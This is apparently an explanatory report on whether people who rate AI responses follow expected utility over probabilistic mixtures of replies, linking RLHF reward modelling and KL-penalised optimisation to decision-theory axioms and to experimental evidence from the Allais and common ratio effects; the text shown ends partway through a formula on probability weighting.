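# Do People Who Rate AI Outputs Obey Expected Utility over Mixtures of Responses?

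## What it means to rate a mixture of AI responses

A mixture of AI responses is a random draw from several possible responses with given probabilities. Rating a mixture means judging, for example, whether a reply that is good every time is better than one that is excellent in 95% of cases and harmful in 5%. Such questions bear on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods in which developers train a language model on people's judgements of its replies. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible replies and draws one each time it responds to a message, and training changes these probabilities. However, raters normally choose between finished replies.

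### Lotteries, expected utility and independence

Decision theorists call any probability distribution over outcomes a lottery. In textbook examples, the outcomes are sums of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a gamble that pays $100 with probability 50%, $300 with probability 30% and $200 with probability 20%. A mixture of responses is a lottery whose outcomes are pieces of text. A single response given every time is also a lottery, in which one outcome has probability 1.

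Expected utility puts a number on a lottery. A utility function gives each outcome a value, higher for better outcomes; one multiplies each value by the probability of its outcome and adds up the results:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose a rater gives the good reply a utility of 1, the excellent one 2 and the harmful one some unknown value h. The steady reply then has an expected utility of 1, and the mixture has 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × h. These are equal when h is −18. The rater should take the steady option if h is lower than that and the gamble if h is higher. Expected utility therefore allows either answer to the opening question, but it restricts which combinations of answers a person can give to different questions.

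Expected utility requires a mixture's value to be linear in the probabilities. If h is −18, moving one percentage point of probability from the excellent reply to the harmful one lowers that value by 0.2 units, whether the risk of harm rises from 0 to 1% or from 50 to 51%. Many people would probably mind the increase from 0 to 1% more.

Linearity rests on a rule about preferences called the independence axiom, one of the four from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility in 1944. Take a rater who prefers the steady reply, S, to the mixture, M. Now let the service be overloaded, so that half of all users get an error message, Z, whichever system the operator runs. With M behind it, the service gives the excellent reply in 47.5% of cases, the harmful one in 2.5% and the error message in 50%. With S behind it, users get the good reply half the time and the error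 message half the time. Under the independence axiom the rater must still prefer the service with S, and must do so for any other rate of errors short of 100%. In notation, for every p above 0 and up to 1:

S ≽ M if and only if pS + (1 − p)Z ≽ pM + (1 − p)Z

where ≽ means "is at least as good as".

The argument for the axiom is that if the error message comes up, the choice of system made no difference, and if it does not, the rater faces the same choice between S and M as before. The argument against it is that the rater may have liked S because it was certain. Once either choice could end in an error message, the chance of an excellent answer may look more tempting. The Allais experiments test for reversals of this sort using sums of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how a rational person ought to choose, and adds that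 typical individuals do not conform to it. How people actually choose matters more for training on human ratings, because the procedure uses the ratings people give.

### From a rater's choice to an average reward

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to earlier work on preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. RLHF usually separates learning what people like from training the model to produce it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting preference data and fitting a reward model to them, and then optimising the language model against that reward model.

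In the collection step, a person sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the person prefers it. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that the developers reduced each answer to a binary label before fitting the reward model. Image generators often show several pictures at once, but the user selects one picture rather than rating the batch, and the developer learns only which one the user selected.

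A reward model is a function, fitted to such choices, that gives each response to a prompt a single number. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of one gives about 73%, and a difference of two gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. The fitting procedure searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each response's score plus random noise. The probability therefore comes from noise in the rater's choice. It doesn't describe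 chance in what a user receives, because both responses are on the screen and neither is uncertain.

Chance of the other kind enters at the optimisation step. Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a rule that gives, for each prompt, a probability distribution over responses. Training looks for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over prompts x:

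Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The sum weights the score of every response y by the probability that the policy produces it. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the model's starting point π_ref, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that movement.

The sum has exactly the form of an expected utility, with reward in place of utility. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) explicitly describes the fine-tuned policy as choosing a distribution over completions to maximise the user's expected utility, subject to the KL penalty. That penalty is not linear in the probabilities, but it comes from developers rather than raters. Developers add it to stop the model from drifting too far as it is trained to maximise an imperfect score. The penalty is also why a trained model still gives mixtures. Without it, a policy could do no better than to give the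 top-scoring response every time, because an average can never exceed its largest member. With it, as Zeng and colleagues show, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that trains on the choices without a separate reward model, starts from this same solution, so it treats mixtures the same way.

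RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert also lists reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and AI feedback increasingly replaces human feedback. When a program checks whether a sum is right, training doesn't depend on human preferences over mixtures in the same way. This report concerns the part of training in which people's preferences set the target.

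In that part, raters compare one certain response with another, while the optimiser compares distributions, valuing each by averaging scores learned from the certain cases. Suppose the reward model gives the excellent reply 2, the good one 1 and the harmful one −6. The mixture then averages 1.6 and beats the steady reply, though no rater was asked to choose between them. If the right score for the harmful reply were −30, the mixture would average 0.4 and lose. The raters' choices can hardly show which score is right. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score of −6 means that people pick the harmful reply over the good one about once in 1,100 comparisons. At −18, where the mixture and the steady reply tie, they do so about once in 178 million. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, whose recipe became the standard one, on 33,000 prompts, which is too few to distinguish between such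 rates.

Lambert tells students in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that RLHF relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to justify a scalar reward, and that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold for raters. Their preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be cyclic when the material is complex, and have many dimensions. These problems arise even when raters choose between single responses, with no mixtures involved. They leave open whether a rater with stable, consistent preferences over single responses would value a 95-to-5 mixture of two of them at the weighted average of their scores.

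### Three ways to show a mixture

The simplest way to show a rater a mixture is to state the probabilities. The screen shows the excellent reply labeled "95%" and the harmful reply labeled "5%", beside the steady alternative. This matches the decision theorist's definition of a lottery exactly, but it requires the rater to weigh the 5%, and people may give it more or less weight than one twentieth.

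A developer can instead show the rater a batch of sampled responses and let them judge roughly how often each sort occurs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, argue for comparing groups of responses because some qualities do not show in a single one. If a model is asked for a random whole number from 0 to 9, nobody has reason to prefer a 3 to a 5, but people may still prefer a model that produces all ten digits equally often to one that always answers 3. Similarly, a picture of "a software engineer" is no better for showing a man than a woman, but a set of pictures that shows almost only men is worse than a more balanced one.

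These examples are a problem for expected utility over single responses. If all ten digits have the same utility, so does every mixture of them, and the rater should be indifferent. The theory can still hold if we redefine the outcome as the whole set of answers a person sees, which is reasonable for someone who uses the model repeatedly, but then a score for each single response is no longer enough. Batches therefore confound tests of the independence axiom, because a rater who prefers one batch may be reacting to risk or simply to variety. The random-number experiment of Wang and colleagues does not help to separate the two, because they built the preferred groups by rule from uniform draws, without asking raters to choose.

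A mixture can also be drawn in two stages, where chance first picks a model and that model then draws its response. This happens when a company sends a random tenth of its traffic to a new version. If the old version always gives the good reply and the new one is the 95-to-5 mixture, a user gets the good reply with probability 90%, the excellent one with 9.5% and the harmful one with 0.5%. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses the same construction in an experiment, with weight θ on one model and 1 − θ on another. An optimiser uses only the multiplied-out probabilities. A person told about the two stages might think differently, for instance by judging each model as a whole and disliking any share for the one that sometimes does harm.

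### What the answers would be good for

One use of rating mixtures is to compare whole policies. A developer ultimately has to choose a model, and a model produces a mixture of responses for each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum remark that a labeller might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3, so for their experiment they made two models that differed on only three prompts. A question about a mixture on a single prompt covers even less of the comparison, and a rater can answer it in about a minute.

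Mixtures also offer a way to measure how much better one response is than another. Choices between single responses give their order and little else. Whitfill and Slocum contrast a response that corrects a spelling mistake with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Raters would pick the corrected version nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay for each improvement, and they suggest choices between lotteries as a method for future work. A rater would choose between a good reply for certain and a mixture of an excellent reply and a harmful one, with the odds varied until the rater is indifferent. If that happens at a 95% chance of the excellent reply and a 5% chance of the harmful one, the step from harmful to good is 19 times as large as the step from good to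 excellent.

That inference is valid only if the rater obeys expected utility. A rater who reacts to a 5% chance as though it were 10% would be indifferent at the same odds when the true ratio was only 9. Training a reward model on such answers would carry the measurement error into the model.

Ordinary methods work worst on rare failures, where the stakes are highest. A batch of ten replies from the 95-to-5 mixture contains no harmful reply about 60% of the time, and a rater who saw such a batch would judge the mixture excellent. A rater would need to see 59 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, or about 3,000 if the failure occurred once in a thousand replies. The standard pipeline avoids this problem by having raters judge the harmful reply as if it were certain to occur, then multiplying that rating by the reply's probability. The result reflects what raters want only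 if they would also discount the harm in proportion to its probability.

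## What reward learning assumes about mixtures: the theorems

An optimiser that averages scores treats raters as if they obeyed expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem states exactly what preferences must be like for that to be right. Take a finite set of outcomes and a person who compares lotteries over them. The theorem's four axioms are:

- Completeness: the person can rank any two lotteries, with ties allowed.
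- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture of them is worse.
- Independence: the rule from the example of the overloaded service, that a shared third lottery never changes the ranking.

A person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if some utility function u exists for which

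p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x)

Any other function that represents the same preferences has the form a·u + b, with a > 0. Choices between lotteries therefore determine the ratios of utility differences, but not the unit or the zero point.

### Why independence makes preference linear

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, verified the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The proof constructs the utility function by assigning the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. For any outcome x in between, there is exactly one probability α at which the person is indifferent between x for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability α and the worst otherwise, and α is the utility of x. The earlier rater was indifferent between the good reply and the 95-to-5 mixture, so the good reply has a utility of 0.95. The utilities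 of 2, 1 and −18 become 1, 0.95 and 0 on this scale.

The next step needs independence. Consider a mixture that gives the good reply with probability 40%, the excellent one with 30% and the harmful one with 30%. The rater is indifferent between the good reply and its 95-to-5 gamble, so under independence we can swap one for the other inside the mixture without changing how the rater ranks it. The excellent reply then has a probability of 30% + 0.4 × 95% = 68%, and the harmful one has 32%. The original mixture is therefore exactly as good as this gamble, and the 0.68 chance of the excellent reply equals the mixture's expected utility, 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0. The same swaps turn any mixture into a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the rater prefers whichever gamble has the higher chance of the best. That chance is a sum of the mixture's probabilities, each multiplied by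 a fixed number, so the value is linear in the probabilities.

The swap puts a gamble inside a mixture and then multiplies out the probabilities. Li defines a lottery as a list of probabilities, one for each outcome, so a two-stage draw and its multiplied-out version are the same lottery, and no axiom is needed to equate them. The theorem therefore cannot represent a rater who values the two differently.

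### From lotteries to language models

A language model is a collection of lotteries, one for each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum give the matching theorem for preferences between whole models (their Theorem A.1). Such preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a reward function r for which the following sum ranks the models correctly:

Σₓ Σᵧ π(y|x) r(x, y)

The proof uses a result from the economics of uncertainty, where a decision maker doesn't know which state of the world will occur and chooses an "act" that yields some lottery over outcomes in each state. Here the states are prompts, the outcomes are responses, and an act is a model. The proof uses a version of the result that lets the value of an outcome depend on the state, because the value of a response depends on the prompt. The sum has no separate weights for how common or how important a prompt is, so the reward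 has to include both.

Their Theorem A.2 says how far the reward function can vary. Two reward functions represent the same preferences if and only if

r′(x, y) = a·r(x, y) + b(x)

with a single positive number a for all prompts and a constant b(x) that can differ from prompt to prompt. Adding ten points to every possible reply to one prompt makes no difference, because every model has to answer that prompt and so every model gains ten points. Doubling the scores on medical prompts alone does make a difference. The optimiser would then give up twice as much quality elsewhere for the same medical improvement.

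Ordinal comparisons can't supply this common scale. Theorem 4.1 states that no algorithm that is given only which of two responses a rater prefers can always find the most preferred model, however many comparisons it is given. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. For example, the first might give the better answer to a medical question and the second might write the better poem. Two people agree on which response is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the medical answer and the other about the poem. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both people, and that model is wrong for one of them.

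Whitfill and Slocum define agreement on a prompt to cover distributions over replies as well as single replies, so the two people in the proof would give the same answers to every lottery question about a single prompt. These questions can measure differences between replies to that prompt, but comparing two prompts requires a choice that involves both, such as one between a 10% chance of the better medical answer and the better poem for certain.

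The same problem arises within a single prompt, as with the earlier scores of −6 and −30 for the harmful reply. The three replies rank in the same order under either score, so error-free choices between single replies cannot distinguish the two scores.

### What each kind of comparison reveals

Real raters sometimes contradict themselves and each other, and under the right assumptions these contradictions carry information. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) asked what could be learned from an unlimited amount of each kind of data. They looked for every change to the reward function that would leave the data exactly the same, because the data cannot determine anything that such a change can alter.

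The theorems are about trajectories, which are sequences of steps that each earn some reward. A trajectory's total reward is its return. Theorem 3.9 shows that noisy comparisons determine every trajectory's return up to one shared constant, if the chance of choosing a trajectory follows the Bradley-Terry formula with a known amount of noise. With a noise parameter of 1, for example, a choice rate of 88% can only come from a difference in return of about two. The rewards of individual steps can still vary in ways that cancel out along the trajectory, and the comparisons can't determine the rewards of steps that never occur.

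Theorem 3.10 concerns comparisons made without error, where much less is certain. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number never changes the data. In some environments, the same is true of any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero. Theorem 3.12 assumes that someone who obeys expected utility chooses between lotteries over trajectories. These choices determine the returns up to a positive multiple and an added constant, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies.

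For responses to a single prompt, with one score each, the results come to this:

| What the rater does | What unlimited data settle | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses between sure responses, with logistic noise of known size | The difference between any two scores | A constant |
| Chooses between sure responses without error | The order of the scores | The size of every difference |
| Chooses between lotteries, obeying expected utility | How large each difference is relative to the others | The unit and a constant |

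A rater who makes mistakes reveals more than one who never does. Skalse and colleagues explain that mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward between two responses grows, so their frequency measures that difference. They also warn that this result depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise and would not hold for many other kinds. Measuring the frequency also takes many repetitions of each comparison, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, so a reward model can only estimate the choice rate from other, similar pairs.

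### The noise scale and the lottery scale

Responses can thus be scored on two scales. A reward model takes its scale from how often raters disagree or err, while an optimiser that averages over mixtures needs the scale defined by choices between lotteries. Skalse and colleagues use the same return function in both theorems, so the two scales agree by assumption in their framework. Neither expected utility theory nor the Bradley-Terry model requires them to agree, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't restrict how often a person makes mistakes, and the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't restrict how a person feels about gambles.

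Suppose a patient asks how much of a medicine to take, and a model can give one of three replies. Reply A states the correct dose in a clear layout. Reply B states the correct dose in a dense paragraph. Reply C looks just like B but gives a dangerously wrong dose. Raters pick A over B 95% of the time, because anyone can see the better layout. They pick B over C only 80% of the time, because many don't notice the error. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward difference is ln(95/5) = 2.94 between A and B, and ln(80/20) = 1.39 between B and C.

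A rater who knows that the dose in C is wrong would accept a gamble between A and C in place of B only if the chance of A were at least 99%. For this rater, B therefore has a utility of 0.99 on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1.

| Scale | A | B | C | 50/50 mixture of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise scale | 4.33 | 1.39 | 0 | 2.17 |
| Lottery scale | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.50 |

The mixture scores higher than B on the noise scale but far lower on the lottery scale. Both scales put the single replies in the same order, so checking whether the reward model ranks A, B and C correctly would not reveal the fault. An optimiser that used the noise scores would choose the mixture over B whenever the chance of A exceeded 32%.

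In this example the scales differ because some raters miss the harm. They could also differ because raters have different tastes, or because a trivial flaw is so obvious that nearly everyone marks it down. The inferred differences also depend on the assumed distribution of the noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 survey, explains that different noise assumptions lead to different fitting objectives, and that the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to Gumbel-distributed noise. Under that model, a choice rate of 99.9% implies a difference 6.3 times as large as a rate of 75%. With normally distributed noise, the ratio is only 4.6.

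The amount of noise can also vary between prompts. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) models this case and shows that choice rates determine only the reward difference divided by the noise, so multiplying both by the same factor on one prompt leaves its choice rates unchanged. But Whitfill and Slocum's Theorem A.2 rules out rescaling the rewards on just one prompt. If raters were twice as noisy on medical questions as on poems, and the reward model assumed equal noise, training would give medical improvements half the weight they should have relative to improvements in poems.

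*ResponseRank* (2025) defends the standard approach. It argues that larger differences in utility push choice rates closer to 0 or 1, so a model that learns to predict those rates also learns the differences, and that the practical success of RLHF suggests this happens. The argument is sound if raters perceive each response's utility with noise of a fixed size and the right shape, and if that same utility governs their choices between lotteries. This seems fairly plausible when the responses differ in a single visible quality, such as how clear an explanation is, but much less so when one difference is in layout and another is a hidden danger. The success of RLHF is also weak evidence about mixtures, because training can improve a model considerably by getting the order of responses right and the sizes of the utility differences only roughly right.

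### Why mixing never helps under expected utility

If a person prefers p to q, independence implies that they also prefer p to any mixture of the two, and any such mixture to q. If they are indifferent between p and q, they are also indifferent between either one and any mixture of them. Li proves both facts on the way to the main theorem. Applying them repeatedly shows that any mixture of many responses contains at least one response that is as good as the whole mixture or better. A rater who prefers a coin toss between two responses to getting either one for certain therefore violates expected utility, whatever the utilities are, so we can test the theory without estimating a utility function.

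It also shows when the size of the differences between replies matters. If a model had to give only one reply to each prompt, and training could produce any policy, a developer would need to know only which reply was best, and error-free ordinal comparisons would be enough to identify it. But training uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. Whitfill and Slocum treat this penalty as a limit on the set of available models, since penalising distance from the starting model is mathematically equivalent to allowing only models within some distance of it. A policy that always gives the best reply may lie outside that limit. The developer must then choose between mixtures of replies, and which mixture is best depends on the size of the differences between the replies.

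The penalty determines how mixed the result is. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the earlier formula for the best policy, with its factor of e^(r/β), from the condition that moving a little probability from one reply to another must bring no gain. This means that the quantity

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

must be the same for every reply to a prompt. Take two replies that start out equally likely and whose scores differ by one. With β = 1, the better one ends up with 73% of their combined probability. With β = 0.1, it gets 99.995%. Two replies with equal scores keep their original ratio for any β above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the penalised problem has only one best policy, and that this policy gives some probability to every response that the starting model could produce.

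Without a KL penalty, training may not preserve a mixture of responses even when they are equally good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how the probabilities change during training. The push each response receives is its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. If two responses are equally good and better than average, the more common one gets the larger push and moves further ahead. Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximising expected reward itself causes the loss of variety, and that a KL penalty only counteracts it.

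*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) adds that a penalty may not preserve much variety either. The reward, the starting model, and the type and strength of the penalty determine the distribution that training aims for, and with a weak penalty this distribution can itself be concentrated on a few responses. So the variety that remains in a trained model comes largely from its starting point and the developer's choice of β. Raters lose nothing when that variety disappears if they obey expected utility, but if they value variety for its own sake, a sum of scores for single responses leaves that value out.

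### A rater with zero tolerance for one kind of harm

In a longer conversation, even a model that never randomises produces a lottery, because nobody knows what the user will write next. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, study preferences over probability distributions of whole conversations. Their Theorem 13 is von Neumann and Morgenstern's result in this setting: a reward function can express the preferences if and only if they satisfy the four axioms. They then ask whether a best policy can exist when no reward function can express the preferences.

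Their Example 12 describes a rater who will accept no risk at all of one kind of harm. The value of a lottery A is

- the expected utility of A, if A has no chance of the harm;
- β × e^P, if A has a probability P above zero of the harm.

This β, which is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, must be negative and lower than the utility of any outcome. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and β is −1. A 1% risk of harm then has a value of −1.01, and a 50% risk has a value of −1.65. Every safe option ranks above every risky one, and between risky options only the size of the risk matters.

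This rater prefers the excellent reply to the good one. Independence requires that preference to remain when each comes with a 5% chance of the harmful reply, but both options then have a value of −1.05, so the rater is indifferent. The rater also violates continuity. Suppose a researcher tried to measure how bad the harmful reply is by offering the rater a choice between the good reply and a gamble on the excellent and harmful ones. No odds would make the rater indifferent. An enormous negative reward for the harmful reply doesn't solve the problem. With rewards of 1 for the good reply, 2 for the excellent one and −1,000,000 for the harmful one, an optimiser would still choose the gamble once the risk of harm fell below about one in a million.

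This rater still has an optimal policy. Theorem 15 replaces independence with a weaker condition that Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency: if B is at least as good as A, then mixing both with the same third lottery leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's. Mixing can turn a strict preference into indifference but can't reverse it. Together with completeness and transitivity, consistency guarantees a deterministic policy that is optimal at every point the conversation can reach. One can find this policy by working backwards, choosing the best final message for each possible history, then the best message before that, and so on. This works because, under consistency, improving one branch of the conversation never makes the whole worse.

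The guarantee doesn't extend to raters whose preferences reverse, as they do in the Allais paradox. Colaço Carr and colleagues construct complete and transitive preferences for which no optimal policy exists. One action is undesirable when judged from the start of the interaction but desirable after a certain history, so no plan can be best at both points. This conflict arises only if the preferences are applied again at a later point, so it need not affect a model that gives a single reply.

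A less extreme version of zero tolerance satisfies independence and violates only continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that a two-part reward can represent it. The first part is −1 for the unsafe outcome and 0 for everything else, and the second measures ordinary quality. The optimiser compares expected values of the first part and uses the second only to break ties. A rater with these preferences still prefers the excellent reply to the good one when both carry a 5% risk of harm. Here too there is an optimal policy that never randomises.

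Both versions are hard to apply to a language model trained with a KL penalty. If the starting model has any chance of producing the harmful reply, every policy that the penalised objective can select also has some chance of producing it. Quality then never affects the choice under the rule in Example 12, and under the two-part rule it affects only the choice between policies with exactly the same risk. Shakerinava and colleagues say that such strict priorities suit only goals that people cannot trade off, and that these may be uncommon in practice.

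A developer could instead allow a small, fixed amount of risk by maximising quality while keeping the probability of harm at or below 1%. Shakerinava and colleagues note that constraints of this kind violate both independence and continuity, and that the best policy may then have to randomise. Suppose one way of answering gives better results but carries a 2% risk of harm, while another gives good results with no risk. A model that always answered the first way would exceed the limit. If it used each way half the time, the risk would be 1%, which is within the limit, and the results would be better on average than if it always gave the safe answer.

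## Choices between money lotteries: the Allais, common ratio and certainty effects

Experimenters have tested the independence axiom mostly with money lotteries. They usually ask each person two questions, chosen so that under expected utility the answer to one determines the answer to the other. Maurice Allais devised the most famous pair in 1952 and published it in 1953. *The Allais Paradox* (Mongin, 2018) shows that Allais meant the pair as an argument about how a rational person may choose, and that economists began to treat it mainly as an empirical test only in the late 1970s.

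### Allais's two questions

One question offers a choice between A and B, the other between C and D:

- A: 100 million francs for certain
- B: 500 million with probability 10%, 100 million with probability 89%, nothing with probability 1%
- C: 100 million with probability 11%, nothing with probability 89%
- D: 500 million with probability 10%, nothing with probability 90%

Allais claimed that very prudent people choose A and D. Under expected utility, choosing A over B means that

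u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0)

Choosing D over C means that

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves

0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100)

The two results contradict each other, so no utility function fits a choice of A and D, however cautious the person is. The same is true of B and C. Only A with C, or B with D, is consistent with expected utility.

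A draw from 100 tickets shows where the conflict comes from (prizes in millions of francs):

| Option | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The other eleven tickets present the same choice in both questions. Only the outcome on the 89 shared tickets changes, from 100 million to nothing, and under independence an outcome that both options share can't affect the choice. Economists call the switch from A to D the common consequence effect, or the Allais paradox. As Mongin points out, the switch is evidence against independence only if people treat a two-stage draw like the single draw you get by multiplying its probabilities.

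In Allais's second example, a person may prefer 100 million for certain to a 98% chance of 500 million, but prefer a 0.98% chance of 500 million to a 1% chance of 100 million. The second choice multiplies both winning probabilities by the same factor, 1/100, which is why this pattern is called the common ratio effect. The overloaded service described earlier has the same form, with a factor of 1/2.

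### Kahneman and Tversky's versions

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested both pairs with more ordinary sums in *Prospect Theory* (1979). The prizes were hypothetical amounts of Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family had about 3,000 pounds a month to live on.

| Safer option | Riskier option | People | Chose safer | Chose riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 72 | 82% | 18% |
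| 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 | 72 | 17% | 83% |
| 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 95 | 80% | 20% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 95 | 35% | 65% |

In the 2,400/2,500 pair, the second question takes a 66% chance of 2,400 away from both options. In the 3,000/4,000 pair, it divides both winning probabilities by four. Under expected utility, neither change should affect anyone's choice, but each reversed the majority choice. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) calculate in *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty or Aversion to Zero?* that at most 35% of the participants can have answered the 2,400/2,500 pair consistently. Kahneman and Tversky attribute both reversals to a certainty effect, in which people give extra weight to a sure outcome compared with a very likely one.

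These answers are easy to reproduce. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. They replicated 94% of the items, with somewhat weaker effects. The pattern also doesn't depend on stated percentages or inexperienced participants. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, offered 156 money managers hypothetical bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones share index. In one question, 68% chose a certain $25,000 over a riskier bet. When an outcome shared by both options changed from $25,000 to nothing, 77% chose the riskier bet. Just over half (53%) made both choices.

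### When the effects appear, vanish or reverse

Experiments with other prizes and probabilities gave much more varied results. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) pooled individual answers from 81 experiments in 29 studies, for a total of 8,947 observations. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) did the same for 143 designs in 39 articles, with 14,909 observations.

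| Result | Allais experiments | Common ratio designs |
|---|---|---|
| Usual effect | 38 (46.9%) | 85 (59.4%) |
| No effect | 27 (33.3%) | 43 (30.1%) |
| Reverse effect | 16 (19.8%) | 15 (10.5%) |

The "usual effect" here means that significantly more people switch from the sure option to the gamble than the other way. It is a poor guide to how many people violate expected utility at all. In one laboratory version that Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller ran with small imaginary prizes, only 4 of 79 participants were inconsistent, but all four switched from the sure option to the gamble, so the experiment counts as showing the paradox. In a small experiment by Colin Camerer, 12 of 20 people were inconsistent, but six switched each way, so it counts as showing no effect. Random mistakes could produce an even split like that, and economists also dispute how much of the common ratio effect is noise.

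Ruggeri and colleagues' successful replication is compatible with these figures because it reused the 1979 questions. The two re-analyses show that those questions combine several features that favour the effects.

Large imaginary prizes are one such feature. Huck and Müller also put Allais's questions to a representative sample of the Dutch population. When the top prize was worth millions of dollars, 34% of 401 people gave Allais's pair of answers. When it was about $28, 15% did so if the money was imaginary and 19% if it was real. In that study, the size of the prizes mattered much more than whether they were paid out. It is unclear whether large real prizes would have the same effect as large imaginary ones. Blavatskyy and colleagues find that as real prizes grow, the Allais effect becomes more common and the common ratio effect less common, though the common ratio estimate is imprecise,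 and all the studies with very high prizes used imaginary money.

Both effects also become more common as the middle prize gets closer to the top one. Each increase of ten percentage points in the ratio of the middle prize to the top prize raises the share of people showing the effect by about 2 percentage points in the Allais data and 1.5 in the common ratio data. In the 2,400/2,500 pair, this ratio is 96%, so a person who takes the sure option gives up very little. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that such close prizes make the questions harder and so lead to more violations.

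The Allais effect can reverse depending on how the probability taken from the middle prize is divided between the top prize and nothing. Option B moves 11 percentage points from the middle prize, 10 to the top prize and 1 to nothing. Experimenters who divide the probability evenly tend to find the reverse effect. Pavlo Blavatskyy offered 70 people either a sure middle prize or a gamble that moved 25 points to a top prize of about $34 and 25 points to nothing. Only 4% gave Allais's pair of answers, while 44% took the gamble over the sure prize and then chose the safer option when neither was sure. One explanation is that people treat similar probabilities as equal. They would then see little difference between a 10% and an 11% chance and choose the larger prize, but they would still see 25% and 50% as different.

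The ratio itself has the strongest influence on the common ratio effect. Lowering it from 0.25, the median in these experiments, to 0.01, the value in Allais's example, raises the share of people showing the effect by about 13 percentage points.

The Allais and common ratio effects are both stronger when each option appears as a plain list of prizes and probabilities. Such lists raise the share of people showing the Allais effect by about 13 percentage points compared with displays that use frequencies or several stages. Replacing a compound lottery with a simple one raises the share showing the common ratio effect by about 21 points. In John Conlisk's 1989 experiment, 44% of the 236 people who saw Allais's questions in their basic form switched in Allais's direction, and 7% switched in the other. Of the 212 people who saw the same prizes and overall odds presented in three steps, 11% switched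 in Allais's direction and 17% in the other.

### Probability weighting

The best-known explanation of these effects is that people act on a distorted version of the stated probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 theory describes the distortion for gains with the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

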